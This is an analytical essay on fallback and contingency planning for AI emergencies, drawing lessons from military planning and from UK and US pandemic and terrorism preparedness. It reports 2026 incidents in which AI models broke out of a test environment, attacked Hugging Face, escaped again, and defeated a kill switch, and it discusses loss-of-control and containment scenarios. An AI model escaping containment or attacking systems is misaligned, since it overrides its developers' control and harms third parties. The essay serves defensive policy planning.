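# Fallback plans for advanced AI: lessons from defense and pandemic planning

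## What a fallback plan is and how it can fail

A fallback plan is one that an organization prepares in advance in case its main approach fails or an emergency overtakes it. Armies write them in case an attack stalls, health ministries in case of a pandemic, and governments in case they lose the capital. Such plans are newer for advanced AI, where the main approach to safety is to train systems that behave as their developers intend, test them, and release them once the tests look good. A fallback plan covers cases where that has not worked, such as when a system turns out to be dangerous partway through training or gets onto computers where nobody meant it to run.

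A rain plan for a garden wedding has most of the same parts. The couple book the village hall as well as the garden, and agree to discuss moving if Friday's noon forecast puts the chance of rain above 50%. That threshold is the trigger, a condition agreed beforehand that calls for a decision on whether to use the plan. Activation is the decision, by someone with authority, to put the plan into effect, which here happens when the couple say "we're moving to the hall". The owner is responsible for keeping the plan current and bringing it to decision-makers. For the wedding, this could be a cousin who keeps the hall's phone number, checks that the booking still stands, looks at the forecast on Friday and rings the couple. In a government, the owner is an office or an official.

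Trigger and activation are easy to confuse, and a lot goes wrong after the first and before the second. The forecast can cross 50% while the couple are at the hairdresser's, so the trigger is met but nobody starts the plan.

### What goes into a plan for AI

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends much the same parts to the US government. It calls for formal plans for specific AI emergencies, with "red lines" or triggers for activating them, a dedicated unit to forecast dangers and alert national security advisers, a clear division of duties among agencies, and regular drills. It works through three emergencies, in which an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists more geopolitical emergencies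 for a government-run effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), including the discovery of unacceptable risks, threats of military action, and a rival reaching AGI.

The simplest measure in a fallback plan is to stop training, and OpenAI did that twice in 2026. In July, during a test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI then paused some aspects of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models that OpenAI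 meant to deploy. The company also held back its largest planned run of that kind while it tried smaller ones. In September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped a second time, because the summer's security upgrades had proved insufficient (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

A company can also halt deployment by withdrawing a model that people already use. Stopping every company at once is much harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that the world would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. This would include ways to monitor AI projects and enforce restrictions on them. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want governments to build the Off Switch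 before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary.

Halting does little about a system that has already escaped. The worst case is called loss of control, meaning that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Observers told Booth that the July attack was the first real-world case, but its immediate consequences were limited, so it was a mild case at most. A containment plan would have to specify who finds, tracks and shuts down the machines that the system has compromised. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organization, asked for such a plan and said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for it.

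Shutting down other people's machines or ordering a company to stop training takes legal power, so the plan should include emergency powers or rely on a law that grants them. An article in AI Frontiers, *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* (2026), favours a narrow government power to pause AI rather than public ownership of the companies.

The last ingredient is a set of draft treaties and agreements that diplomats hold ready until governments are willing to sign them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for these, drawing on how crises in other fields led to global action. Chatham House, the London policy institute that the study was written for, found that governments seldom create new governance mechanisms in response to a crisis and more often put existing ones to work quickly.

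### Five failures

Fallback planning for an outdoor wedding can fail in five ways. First, it rains and the couple never booked a hall. Second, they booked one, but the cousin is away and nobody mentions it. Third, they decide to move too late, at noon on Saturday, when the caterers are already laying tables on the lawn. Fourth, the hall is ready, but the registrar has broken a leg, which a hall doesn't solve. Fifth, they move eighty people indoors unnecessarily, because the afternoon stays sunny.

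Governments have failed in all five ways. For the first, having no plan, Chorev and Predd (2025) cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that in each case American policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take, and then had to scramble. This argument relies on some hindsight, because the list includes only shocks that happened, and a government that planned for every force it could foresee would need a great many plans. Still, having no plan is a different problem from the other four failures, which all start with a written plan.

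| Failure | Historical case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the plan | The US pandemic playbook of 2016 | White House staff wrote it under one president; the next administration did not follow it when COVID-19 arrived |
| Leaders open it too late | The World Health Organization's Ebola alarm of 2014 | Guinea reported the outbreak in March; the organization declared an international emergency in August |
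| The plan does not fit the event | The UK's influenza plan of 2011 | Officials had prepared mainly for influenza and met a coronavirus |
| Leaders use it and no emergency comes | The US swine flu campaign of 1976 | The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came |

Avoiding one of these failures, acting too early, can lead to another, acting too late. A leader who fears a repeat of 1976 will wait for more evidence, and may then start the plan in August instead of March. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a forum memo that circulated among AI policy people, recommends that every AI organization keep a detailed list of tasks for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the top issue in American life. It also warns that anyone who acts on the list too early and turns out to be wrong will "poison the well" for everybody else, and so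 predicts that people will use the list later than they should.

According to the memo, an imperfect plan is better than none, even though most organizations will guess the wrong crisis. That seems right most of the time, but people under pressure use the ideas they already have, including bad ones. The memo includes a counterexample. After September 11, the US government turned old reports on intelligence reform into law, but it also picked Iraq as an enemy based on past history.

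### The arithmetic of a chain

For a fallback plan to work in an emergency, it has to fit the event, and somebody has to detect the trigger. The plan also needs an owner who brings it forward and somebody with the authority to activate it. The staff, tools, legal orders and other means of carrying it out have to exist, and the leader has to be willing to act.

Give each of these six conditions an 80% chance and assume that they are independent, so that meeting one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is the product:

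0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

So a plan with six fairly good links works about one time in four. If each link is 95% reliable, the plan works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). For the plan to work 90% of the time, each link has to be about 98% reliable.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, for AI or for anything else in the table, so the 80% is only an illustration. Even if the plan's writers made its fit perfect, the chance of success would rise only from 26% to 33%, because the other five conditions, which depend on things outside the document, would still be at 80%.

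OpenAI had examples of two weak links this year. One was a trigger that nobody acted on. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The other was the means of responding, a kill switch that failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

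Independence is the doubtful assumption. An attentive government will tend to have an owner for the plan and the staff to carry it out and a leader who has read it, and a distracted government will tend to lack all of them together. Correlation of this sort helps, on average. Imagine that half of governments are attentive, with each condition at 95%, and half are distracted, with each at 65%. The average for each condition is still 80%. But the attentive half succeed 74% of the time and the distracted half about 8%, so the overall chance is 41%, well above 26%. At the extreme, where the six conditions always stand or fall together, the chain is as good as a single link, 80%. (Correlation can run the other way too. If a strict legal test for emergency powers makes the authority clear but the leader reluctant, the total can drop below 26%.)

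But distracted governments probably have more emergencies, because the inattention that leaves a plan without an owner also lets the main approach fail. If they have three times as many, three in four emergencies happen under a distracted government, and the plan works in about 24% of all emergencies, which erases the gain from correlation. Planners need to know how likely each condition is to hold given that the main approach has just failed, and that probability may be much lower than in normal times.

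Planners can avoid the independence problem by estimating the links in order, each on the assumption that the earlier ones held. They would estimate how likely the owner is to get the trigger in front of the leader once somebody has detected it, then how likely the leader is to decide in time after seeing it. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer whether or not the links are correlated.

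The chain covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out the fifth failure. A planner can easily improve the trigger link by setting the trigger so low that it goes off every month, whether or not there is an emergency.

### Plan for the crisis, or prevent it?

Joel Predd, a researcher at RAND, argued in a 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*, that fallback plans are worth substantial investment even if most are this fragile. Smith and colleagues, including Predd, restate the argument. The effects of AGI could be enormous, but nobody can say what form they will take, so governments are unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. More probably, policy will evolve through responses to crises and incidents. Governments can prepare for crises, and those that do will have more options when one comes.

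If this is right, contingency plans will make up a large part of AI policy, and they deserve more attention than they have had. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risk.

The argument depends mainly on its forecast that policy will follow crises. Chatham House's finding that governments reach for existing mechanisms supports the next step, that plans prepared in advance have a real chance of becoming law. OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the forecast on a small scale, as it introduced new security protocols after the July attack and worked on them further after the September crisis. But it may also show that the response to the first crisis was not good enough to stop the second. Chatham House cautions that crises in themselves guarantee neither progress nor good practice.

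The opposing view is that effort should go into prevention. Barnett and Scher hold that humanity should not build AI systems that could cause its extinction until it has justified confidence in a good outcome. On that view, by the time a fallback plan is needed, it may be too late to do anything. Some of the evidence for this comes from Predd's side. Many of the players in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as it had in their scenario.

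Another worry is that people who are busy preparing for the crisis will stop pushing for policies that might avert it. A commenter under the February 2020 checklist memo asked whether now was the time to push. The reply was that people should both prepare and push, but it didn't address how to divide a budget between the two.

Suppose a plan works 26% of the time and halves the harm when it works. It then removes 13% of the expected harm, as much as preventive work that makes the emergency 13% less likely. If each of the six conditions were 95% likely to hold, the equivalent would be 37%, which most preventive programmes would struggle to match. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the plan halves the harm. That is plausible for a cyberattack by an escaped system that engineers can still track down. For an irreversible loss of control, a plan that starts after the event removes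 close to none of the harm, even if all six conditions are met.

So the two camps disagree less about planning than about which emergencies leave time to respond, and some measures hardly differ in whether they count as prevention or fallback. The Off Switch is meant to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes it, which makes it preventive, but it is also a fallback that governments would have to build, staff and rehearse years before using it. For an emergency that nobody can undo, the trigger has to be an earlier event, such as a bad result on a safety test or a small escape like the one in July.

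## Deciding which emergencies to plan for

Planners have two main ways of choosing which emergencies to prepare for. In scenario planning, officials list possible threats, rank them by estimated likelihood and harm, and write a plan for the worst. In capability-based planning, they identify what a government would need to be able to do across many different scenarios, such as cutting off computing power.

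The couple with the garden wedding used scenario planning. They chose one scenario, rain, and booked a hall. A capability planner would also have imagined a heatwave, a power cut and an injured registrar, and looked for measures that would help in several of these cases. A way to message all eighty guests at once would help in all of them, and costs less than a hall.

### Britain prepares for influenza

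From 2005 until just before COVID-19, the UK government ranked pandemic influenza first among threats. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes a briefing that Matt Hancock received on becoming health secretary in 2018. Officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

A crude way to rank threats is to multiply the two numbers, which gives 22,500 expected deaths a year for influenza. The only other scenario for a new infectious disease in the risk assessments involved 200 deaths in the 2019 version. Even if that happened every year, the expected deaths from influenza would be more than a hundred times higher.

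That sum is correct, but the list had no scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza does. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their expert advisers had said another such outbreak was likely but declined to estimate its size.

This ranking led to the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), which took in the lessons of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and was never updated. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy considered it almost certainly impossible to contain the virus, so it aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Healthy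 people would carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, and the government would rely on them to follow its advice voluntarily.

According to Hallett, the strategy did not mention suppression, which means cutting transmission enough to make infections fall. Nobody had worked out when a lockdown might be justified, and the Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. Contact tracing was routine for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but it was part of a separate programme, and nobody had prepared to do it nationwide. The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* shows that a national rehearsal also covered only flu. Officials believed that the plan would work for other infections too ("ready for flu, ready for anything"), but ministers almost entirely abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

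People disagree about what the mistake was. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms, which the influenza planners had not anticipated. That explanation looks weak, because Hallett lists symptomless infection as widespread in all five influenza pandemics from 1918 to 2009. Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus mattered less than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had kept the strategy for a year and a half, so he had an interest in saying this, but the record mostly supports him. A severe influenza with no effective drug would also have raised the question of whether to hold the disease back, which the plan did not answer.

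Writing more scenarios would help if the mistake was picking the wrong disease, but if the mistake was the doctrine, it would help only if planners also asked what the country could do in each scenario. Hallett recommends doing both. Risk assessments should cover a range of scenarios for each kind of emergency, give less weight to likelihood, and consider prevention, knock-on effects, vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities. Governments should reassess their strategy at least every three years. Hallett also wants planners to work out which capabilities each risk calls for, and then how the country's existing capabilities affect the size of that risk. For example, being able to trace contacts on a large scale reduces a country's pandemic risk.

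Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. This is a serious objection, and it also applies to AI. But it doesn't excuse the failure to plan for a coronavirus pandemic. Such a pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, and covering it would have taken one more scenario.

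### America prepares for terrorism

Capability-based planning has its own problems, and the United States was the first to encounter them. *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) traces the method to the US Department of Defense. From 1962, the department planned for a few specific threats. This approach left it well prepared for those threats but poorly prepared for others, and tended to justify programmes the armed services already had. In 2001, the department proposed planning for what an enemy might be able to do, whoever the enemy was.

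The Department of Homeland Security soon borrowed the method. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit for Congress, describes the steps. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. The department listed every task the scenarios would require, more than 1,600, and identified about 300 as critical. It then grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or getting preventive medicine to everyone in an affected area.

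Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a government fact sheet on the method published less than four years after September 11, said that the country "must prepare for the next major event, not the last one".

The officials left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, and industrial accidents because responders already knew tested ways to handle them, or because another scenario covered the same needs. They did not rank the scenarios by probability because nobody could estimate the odds of a terrorist attack with any confidence.

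The lopsided set did less damage than one might expect. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks, although every capability for preventing an emergency concerned terrorism. But GAO could count only the capabilities on the list, and one needed only in a flood could not have been listed. Caudle adds that the department never stated its rules for what went on the lists. It also had consultants draft the material and asked states and cities to react, whereas defense planners would have made them partners. Officials later replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities", and *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches the old entries to the new ones.

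So a capability planner still has to choose emergencies, because the choice of scenarios shapes the list of capabilities.

### The AI pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce applied the method to AI. They drew on decision making under deep uncertainty, a field that deals with problems where experts cannot agree on the odds. Its analysts test options against many futures rather than planning for the most likely one. They prefer options that hold up in most of those futures, and they revise their choice when agreed warning signs appear. Dutch flood planners have worked this way. AI seems a good candidate for this approach because expert forecasts of when advanced systems will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

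The team fixed three yes-or-no axes for each of four classes of threat before collecting any scenarios, to avoid a lopsided set like the American one.

| Threat class | Three yes-or-no axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
| Power concentration | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is that actor authorized to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
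| AI and biology | Intended? Authorized? Concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended? Concentrated? Without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give 8 combinations per class, or 32 in all. The team gathered 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers) and took the most severe one when several fitted the same combination. The axes make bias easier to see, though they don't remove it. For example, an axis of intended against unintended would have put all 12 American terrorism scenarios on the same side.

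The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". A rater judges each capability against each scenario with three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales.

Mengesha and colleagues give no complete rating, so this example illustrates their rules. An unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The capability being rated is containing computing power, which here means ordering cloud companies to shut machines down. The rater first has to decide when the government would use it. On day one the developer reports the escape, so the need exists and the government would want to act, but nobody knows which machines to shut down. On day three investigators trace the rented accounts. The order could now reach the right machines for the first time, so the rater judges the capability as of that day.

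| Criterion | Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | The copies are running on machines that somebody can switch off |
| Effectiveness (1–3) | How far does it change the outcome? | 2 | It stops the known copies and may miss others |
| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes | Nothing else stops the machines if a company refuses |
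| Externalities (1–3) | How much harm does the measure itself do? | 2 | Other customers lose service |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | It needs a legal power and a known contact at each company |

A government can then apply the decision rule that suits it. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities, so this one passes. It also passes the "load-bearing" rule, which requires a capability to be necessary and at least partly effective. It fails the "decisive-only" rule, which requires a 3 for effectiveness. A capability's final score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

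The ratings depend on guesses about things that governments have rarely or never done. For example, if every cloud company would shut the machines down after a phone call, the order would be unnecessary, and the passing rating that the conclusion depends on would no longer hold.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two kinds of coordination, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in nearly every scenario but seldom ends the crisis. Mobilizing institutions passed that rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system passed in 32%, the highest share.

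Twelve of the 13 capabilities would mostly need advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%), followed by power concentration (57%). It was smaller for biology (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), because existing institutions could do some of the work.

Mengesha and colleagues find that a loss-of-control scenario can require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. They conclude that a government with only part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the 12 has a 95% chance of being in place, independently of the others, a government has the full set 54% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to 7%.

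That may be too bleak. Twelve is the maximum across the scenarios, and a yes-or-no gate gives no credit for a capability that half works, though shutting down half the copies might gain a useful week. Any measure that another necessary measure depends on also counts as "necessary", so one indispensable step makes its supporting steps necessary too. But the team left 52 capabilities unrated, and some of those may also be indispensable.

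At the other extreme, in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the capabilities the team rated was indispensable or decisive. Emergency response may not work for some emergencies, in which case the effort belongs in prevention.

### How far to trust the ratings

Mengesha and colleagues say that their specific ranking is tentative, as it must be with so few raters. Two colleagues who read the same material may agree on a rating and both be wrong. The ratings also cover only what a generic competent government would need, not what any actual government has.

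A less obvious weakness is that every scenario counts equally, so a capability's score depends on how many scenarios of each type the library contains. If one capability helps in eight cyberattack scenarios and another helps in eight power-concentration scenarios, they get the same score, even if the cyberattacks are twenty times as likely. The team left weights out on purpose, because setting them would require the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid.

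Planners can get around this by running the ranking several times with different weights. If the same capabilities come out on top each time, they can stop arguing about the odds, and if not, they know which disagreement matters. RAND developed a related method for the US Air Force, in which senior leaders openly state their subjective judgments of probability and harm across several futures. The pilot's ranking stayed fairly stable when the team varied the government's goals, but the team did not vary the odds.

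The team also set no triggers for investment. A government could use the method to decide which capabilities to hold, but not when to start investing in those it would need only if a particular danger came closer.

### What a detailed plan adds

Detailed plans for a single threat have a good record in at least one case. Iskander, Strikas and colleagues (2013), in *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, describe thirty years of American work on influenza. By the end, the government was buying enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population and paying to modernize vaccine production, with the aim of protecting everyone within six months of a pandemic's start. In September 2008, regulators approved laboratory tests that could distinguish a new influenza virus from the seasonal ones. Such a virus caused a pandemic seven months later, and Iskander and colleagues argue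 that the response showed the value of the planning. Most of them worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had led much of the planning, so they were partly evaluating their own agency's work. But the planning did produce drugs and tests that nobody could have produced in a week.

A capability list would probably not have produced them either. "Be able to distribute medicine" doesn't specify which medicine to buy or how much. A planner who has a particular virus in mind can place an order with a supplier. Unlike a list, a day-by-day account of a single emergency also shows which step has to come first.

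Before 2009, American planners worried most about a bird flu, H5N1. Their plan also covered the swine flu that came instead, H1N1, but the British plan did not cover a coronavirus. So it helps to know which emergencies are similar enough to share a plan. The UK health department, DHSC, treats the route of transmission as central to building capabilities in its newer pandemic strategy, because an infection carried by insects calls for different measures from an airborne one.

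AI emergencies might similarly be grouped by where the dangerous system is running. If it is on the developer's own servers, officials need one company to act. If it is on rented cloud machines, they need several companies to act, perhaps in several countries. If it is on hijacked computers, or on the laptops of people who downloaded the model, officials may have nobody to contact. Emergencies with quite different causes could share most of a plan if the system runs in the same kind of place.

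### Combining the two methods

A planner could use capabilities to decide what to build first and detailed scenarios to test whether it would work. There is some precedent for combining them. In 2011 the PPD-8 Implementation Team, US officials carrying out a presidential directive on preparedness, planned to use a national risk assessment to decide which capabilities the country needed and at what level.

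The first step for AI planners is to write a wide set of short scenarios, perhaps a paragraph each, spread across axes they have already written down. They should not drop a scenario merely because it is unlikely. Hammond's point about staff applies here, because rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means rating 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgments for each. A small office could start with a dozen capabilities, as the pilot did, and add more each year.

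The next priority is capabilities that score well under most rules, and some of these cost little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. In the UK, this work could be part of the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities in 2026. However, no UK office is yet responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require.

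The planner returns to likelihood and severity when choosing a few scenarios to plan for in detail. The best candidates are plausible, severe emergencies that require many capabilities at once and leave no time to improvise. The pilot's evidence suggests loss of control, for which researchers at RAND have already outlined a response plan. The planner should write each plan in separable parts, as Chatham House advises for ready-made international strategies, so that officials can use, for example, the part on cloud companies even when the rest doesn't apply.

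Before finishing a detailed plan, planners should change one assumption at a time and check which parts of the plan fail. If the plan is for a model that escapes by accident, they should also test it against a case in which somebody released the model deliberately and is working to keep it running. British officials could have done the same in 2011 by planning for a virus that spread as widely as influenza but might be containable, which would have forced them to ask who would trace contacts.

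## Writing the plan with branches, sequels and decision points

A planner can change one assumption at a time only if somebody has written the assumptions down. Joint Publication 5-0, the US armed forces' main planning manual, requires military planners to do so. Much of the manual is about moving troops, but a ministry or an AI company could, with little change, use its methods for handling a plan that goes wrong.

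### The parts of a military plan

The manual's 2020 edition, *Joint Planning*, sets out seven steps. The staff receive the task, analyse it, develop several possible courses of action, play each one out in a war game and compare them. The commander then approves one, and the staff write the plan only after that. The order matters because a leader who doesn't see a plan until it is finished can do little except accept or reject it.

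Early in this work, planners make assumptions, which are things they treat as true because they cannot continue without them. For example, they might assume that a neighbouring country will open its ports. Assumptions must be realistic, and planners may not assume away an enemy's strengths to make the plan work. While the plan is waiting to be used, the staff try to replace assumptions with facts.

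A branch is an alternative course built into the plan in case events depart from its assumptions. A sequel is the operation that follows the current one, and planners prepare versions of it for success, stalemate and defeat. The garden wedding plan assumes dry weather, so moving to the village hall if it rains is a branch. The evening party is a sequel because it follows the ceremony wherever that takes place, and somebody has to work out how the party changes if the ceremony runs two hours late.

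A decision point is the latest time or event at which a leader can choose between courses of action and still have the choice take effect. Planners find it by working backwards. If the ceremony starts at two and the caterers need four hours to set up in the hall, the couple must decide by ten on Saturday morning. Friday's forecast is the trigger, but it only starts the discussion. Without a decision point, the discussion could run past ten and leave the caterers too little time to set up.

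For each decision, the staff also list the facts the commander will need by then, which the manual calls critical information requirements, and assign someone to collect them. The couple need the Saturday morning forecast and confirmation that the hall is unlocked.

Not every emergency deserves the same amount of work, so military planners use four levels of detail.

| Level | Name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
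| 1 | Commander's estimate | A short comparison of possible courses, with a recommendation |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept, main forces and rough timing of one course |
| 3 | Concept plan | The base plan with some of its annexes, to expand when needed |
| 4 | Operation plan | All the annexes, usually with a schedule of which units move when |

A small office planning for AI emergencies could write a dozen level 1 plans in the time it would take to write one level 4 plan. The level should depend mostly on how much warning the office expects, because staff can finish a level 2 plan during a crisis that lasts months but not during one that lasts a day.

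Finally, commanders assess their plans continually, and after a review they can refine the plan, adapt it to new conditions, terminate it or execute it. The option to terminate is useful. Britain's influenza strategy was still in force nine years after officials wrote it, and nobody had been required to say whether it should be.

### Why a contingency plan is a branch

The previous edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (2017), introduced the rule that contingency plans are branches and sequels of a campaign plan. A campaign plan covers what a regional command does every day outside combat, such as holding exercises with allies and keeping ships in the area.

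A planner on the Joint Staff explained the change in a 2017 article for National Defense University Press. The daily campaign pursues American aims short of armed conflict and sets up the conditions that a contingency plan would need. The contingency plan should give leaders several options, including ways to de-escalate and return to the campaign, which a plan kept separate from the campaign tends to lack.

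Linking the plans also helps keep the contingency plan's assumptions current. Under the 2017 edition, campaign assessors must consider what their findings mean for those assumptions. If a neighbour closes a port to routine visits, planners who were relying on that port for a war should hear about it the same month.

For an AI company, the campaign plan is its ordinary safety work, which includes monitoring its models, controlling who can copy them and testing them before release. A containment plan written as a branch would start from a named failure in that work and use the same logs and many of the same people. If the monitoring has failed, a branch that relies on it will fail too, a drawback the military version shares. At least one branch should therefore assume that the company's own logs are wrong and that the first report comes from someone outside the company.

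### Saudi Arabia, 1990

Through the 1980s, US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, planned mainly for a Soviet invasion of Iran. In November 1989 its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told his staff to rewrite the plan for an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. They rehearsed the draft in July 1990 in an exercise called Internal Look. In the exercise, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, six Iraqi divisions advanced 124 miles into Saudi Arabia and inflicted 50% losses on the airborne corps that held Dhahran, a city on the Gulf coast.

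Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and within a week American troops were on their way to Saudi Arabia. The draft plan had a concept and a list of forces, but nobody had finished the schedule of which unit would travel when, so the staff had to build it while the first units were moving. They finished within weeks, helped by having debated operations in the same area in July.

The plan had almost no branches, though. Saddam Hussein had taken hostages, and Schwarzkopf had to consider what would happen if the Iraqis executed them, stormed the US embassy or used chemical weapons. He realized he had few or no military options to offer the president and asked the Air Force for help. The work shifted from his headquarters in Florida to Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in the Pentagon, which designed a bombing campaign.

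The plan also had no usable sequel for driving Iraq out of Kuwait. Four Army planners arrived in Saudi Arabia in mid-September to work on one, and the ground attack began more than five months later, on 24 February 1991. They had that long only because the Iraqi army stopped at the Saudi border. If it had kept going in August, as it did in Internal Look, the Americans would have fought with whatever they had written by then.

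So 1990 was a qualified success for a rehearsed draft plan. It is hard to know how much the plan contributed, since the United States also had a very large army, built for a war with the Soviet Union, and Saudi ports and airfields to land it at.

### Iraq, 2003

General Anthony Zinni, who later held Schwarzkopf's post, saw that his command's plans lacked a sequel. After the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998, he realized that he had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild the country. He organized a war game called Desert Crossing to find out what such a plan would need. It led up to a seminar on 28–30 June 1999, where, according to the Hoover Institution, Central Command presented a draft plan to more than 70 people from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the White House's National Security Council.

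Strother (2006), in *Post-Saddam Iraq*, introduces the declassified papers, which describe most of what later went wrong. Participants warned that removing Saddam could bring rival forces "bidding for power", split the country along religious or ethnic lines and draw in its neighbours. Even with secure borders and civil order, a new government might fail if Iraqis saw it as weak or subservient to outsiders. According to the website 911plus, the game also showed that the United States had too little information about the Iraqis who might replace Saddam.

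Zinni then asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and others to take on parts of a reconstruction plan. He later said they were not interested. He retired in 2000, and when an invasion looked likely he called Central Command to suggest they revisit Desert Crossing. The staff had never heard of it, and told him the Pentagon would do that planning anyway.

Air Force General Victor Renuart gave a different account. He said that Central Command considered the exercise's conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions, when the planners wanted one, with light infantry. Both accounts may be true of different people in a large headquarters, but they point to different faults. If the staff forgot Desert Crossing, the plan needed an owner. If they rejected it, as they were entitled to, they were assuming that a smaller force could keep order, and needed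 a branch in case it couldn't.

Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, and the first version by his successor, General Tommy Franks, called for 385,000. According to Strother, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 240,000 fewer than Zinni had wanted, or about 160,000. Zinni had also proposed a civilian authority with offices in all 18 provinces, but the one the Americans set up was only in Baghdad.

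A better sequel might not have rescued the occupation. The evidence for Zinni's foresight comes mainly from Zinni himself, who had publicly opposed the war before it began. Thomas Blanton, who directed the archive that published the papers, said in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that they suggested the United States would have ended up with a failed state even with 400,000 troops. If he was right, the sequel would have been most useful before the war, when leaders could have weighed an honest account of what follows victory in deciding whether to invade.

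A likely reason for the contrast with 1990 is that the sequel, rebuilding Iraq, was not Central Command's own job. It needed civilian departments that had declined to write their parts. Defending Saudi Arabia was Central Command's job, and the people who rehearsed that plan in July 1990 used it in August. Shortage of time cannot explain the contrast, because Schwarzkopf had less than seven months between the invasion of Kuwait and the ground war, while in 2003 the United States chose the date itself, almost four years after Desert Crossing. Nor did officers lack a word for the problem, since they had known the term "sequel" since the 1980s.

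AI companies will face a similar problem. A company can write the plan for shutting down its own model, but what follows may involve the police, foreign governments and the owners of other computers. If those parties have not agreed to their parts, the company has no sequel, even if its plan includes a well-written section on one.

### An escaped model and a 16-hour window

Suppose a company's security team receives an alert that copies of its newest model are running outside the company's systems. The engineers estimate that the copies will need 16 hours from the alert to spread to machines nobody can trace. Confirming the report takes 6 hours, convening the company's leaders takes 4, and cutting off the copies' access to computers takes 12. Done one after the other, these steps take 22 hours, which is 6 hours too long.

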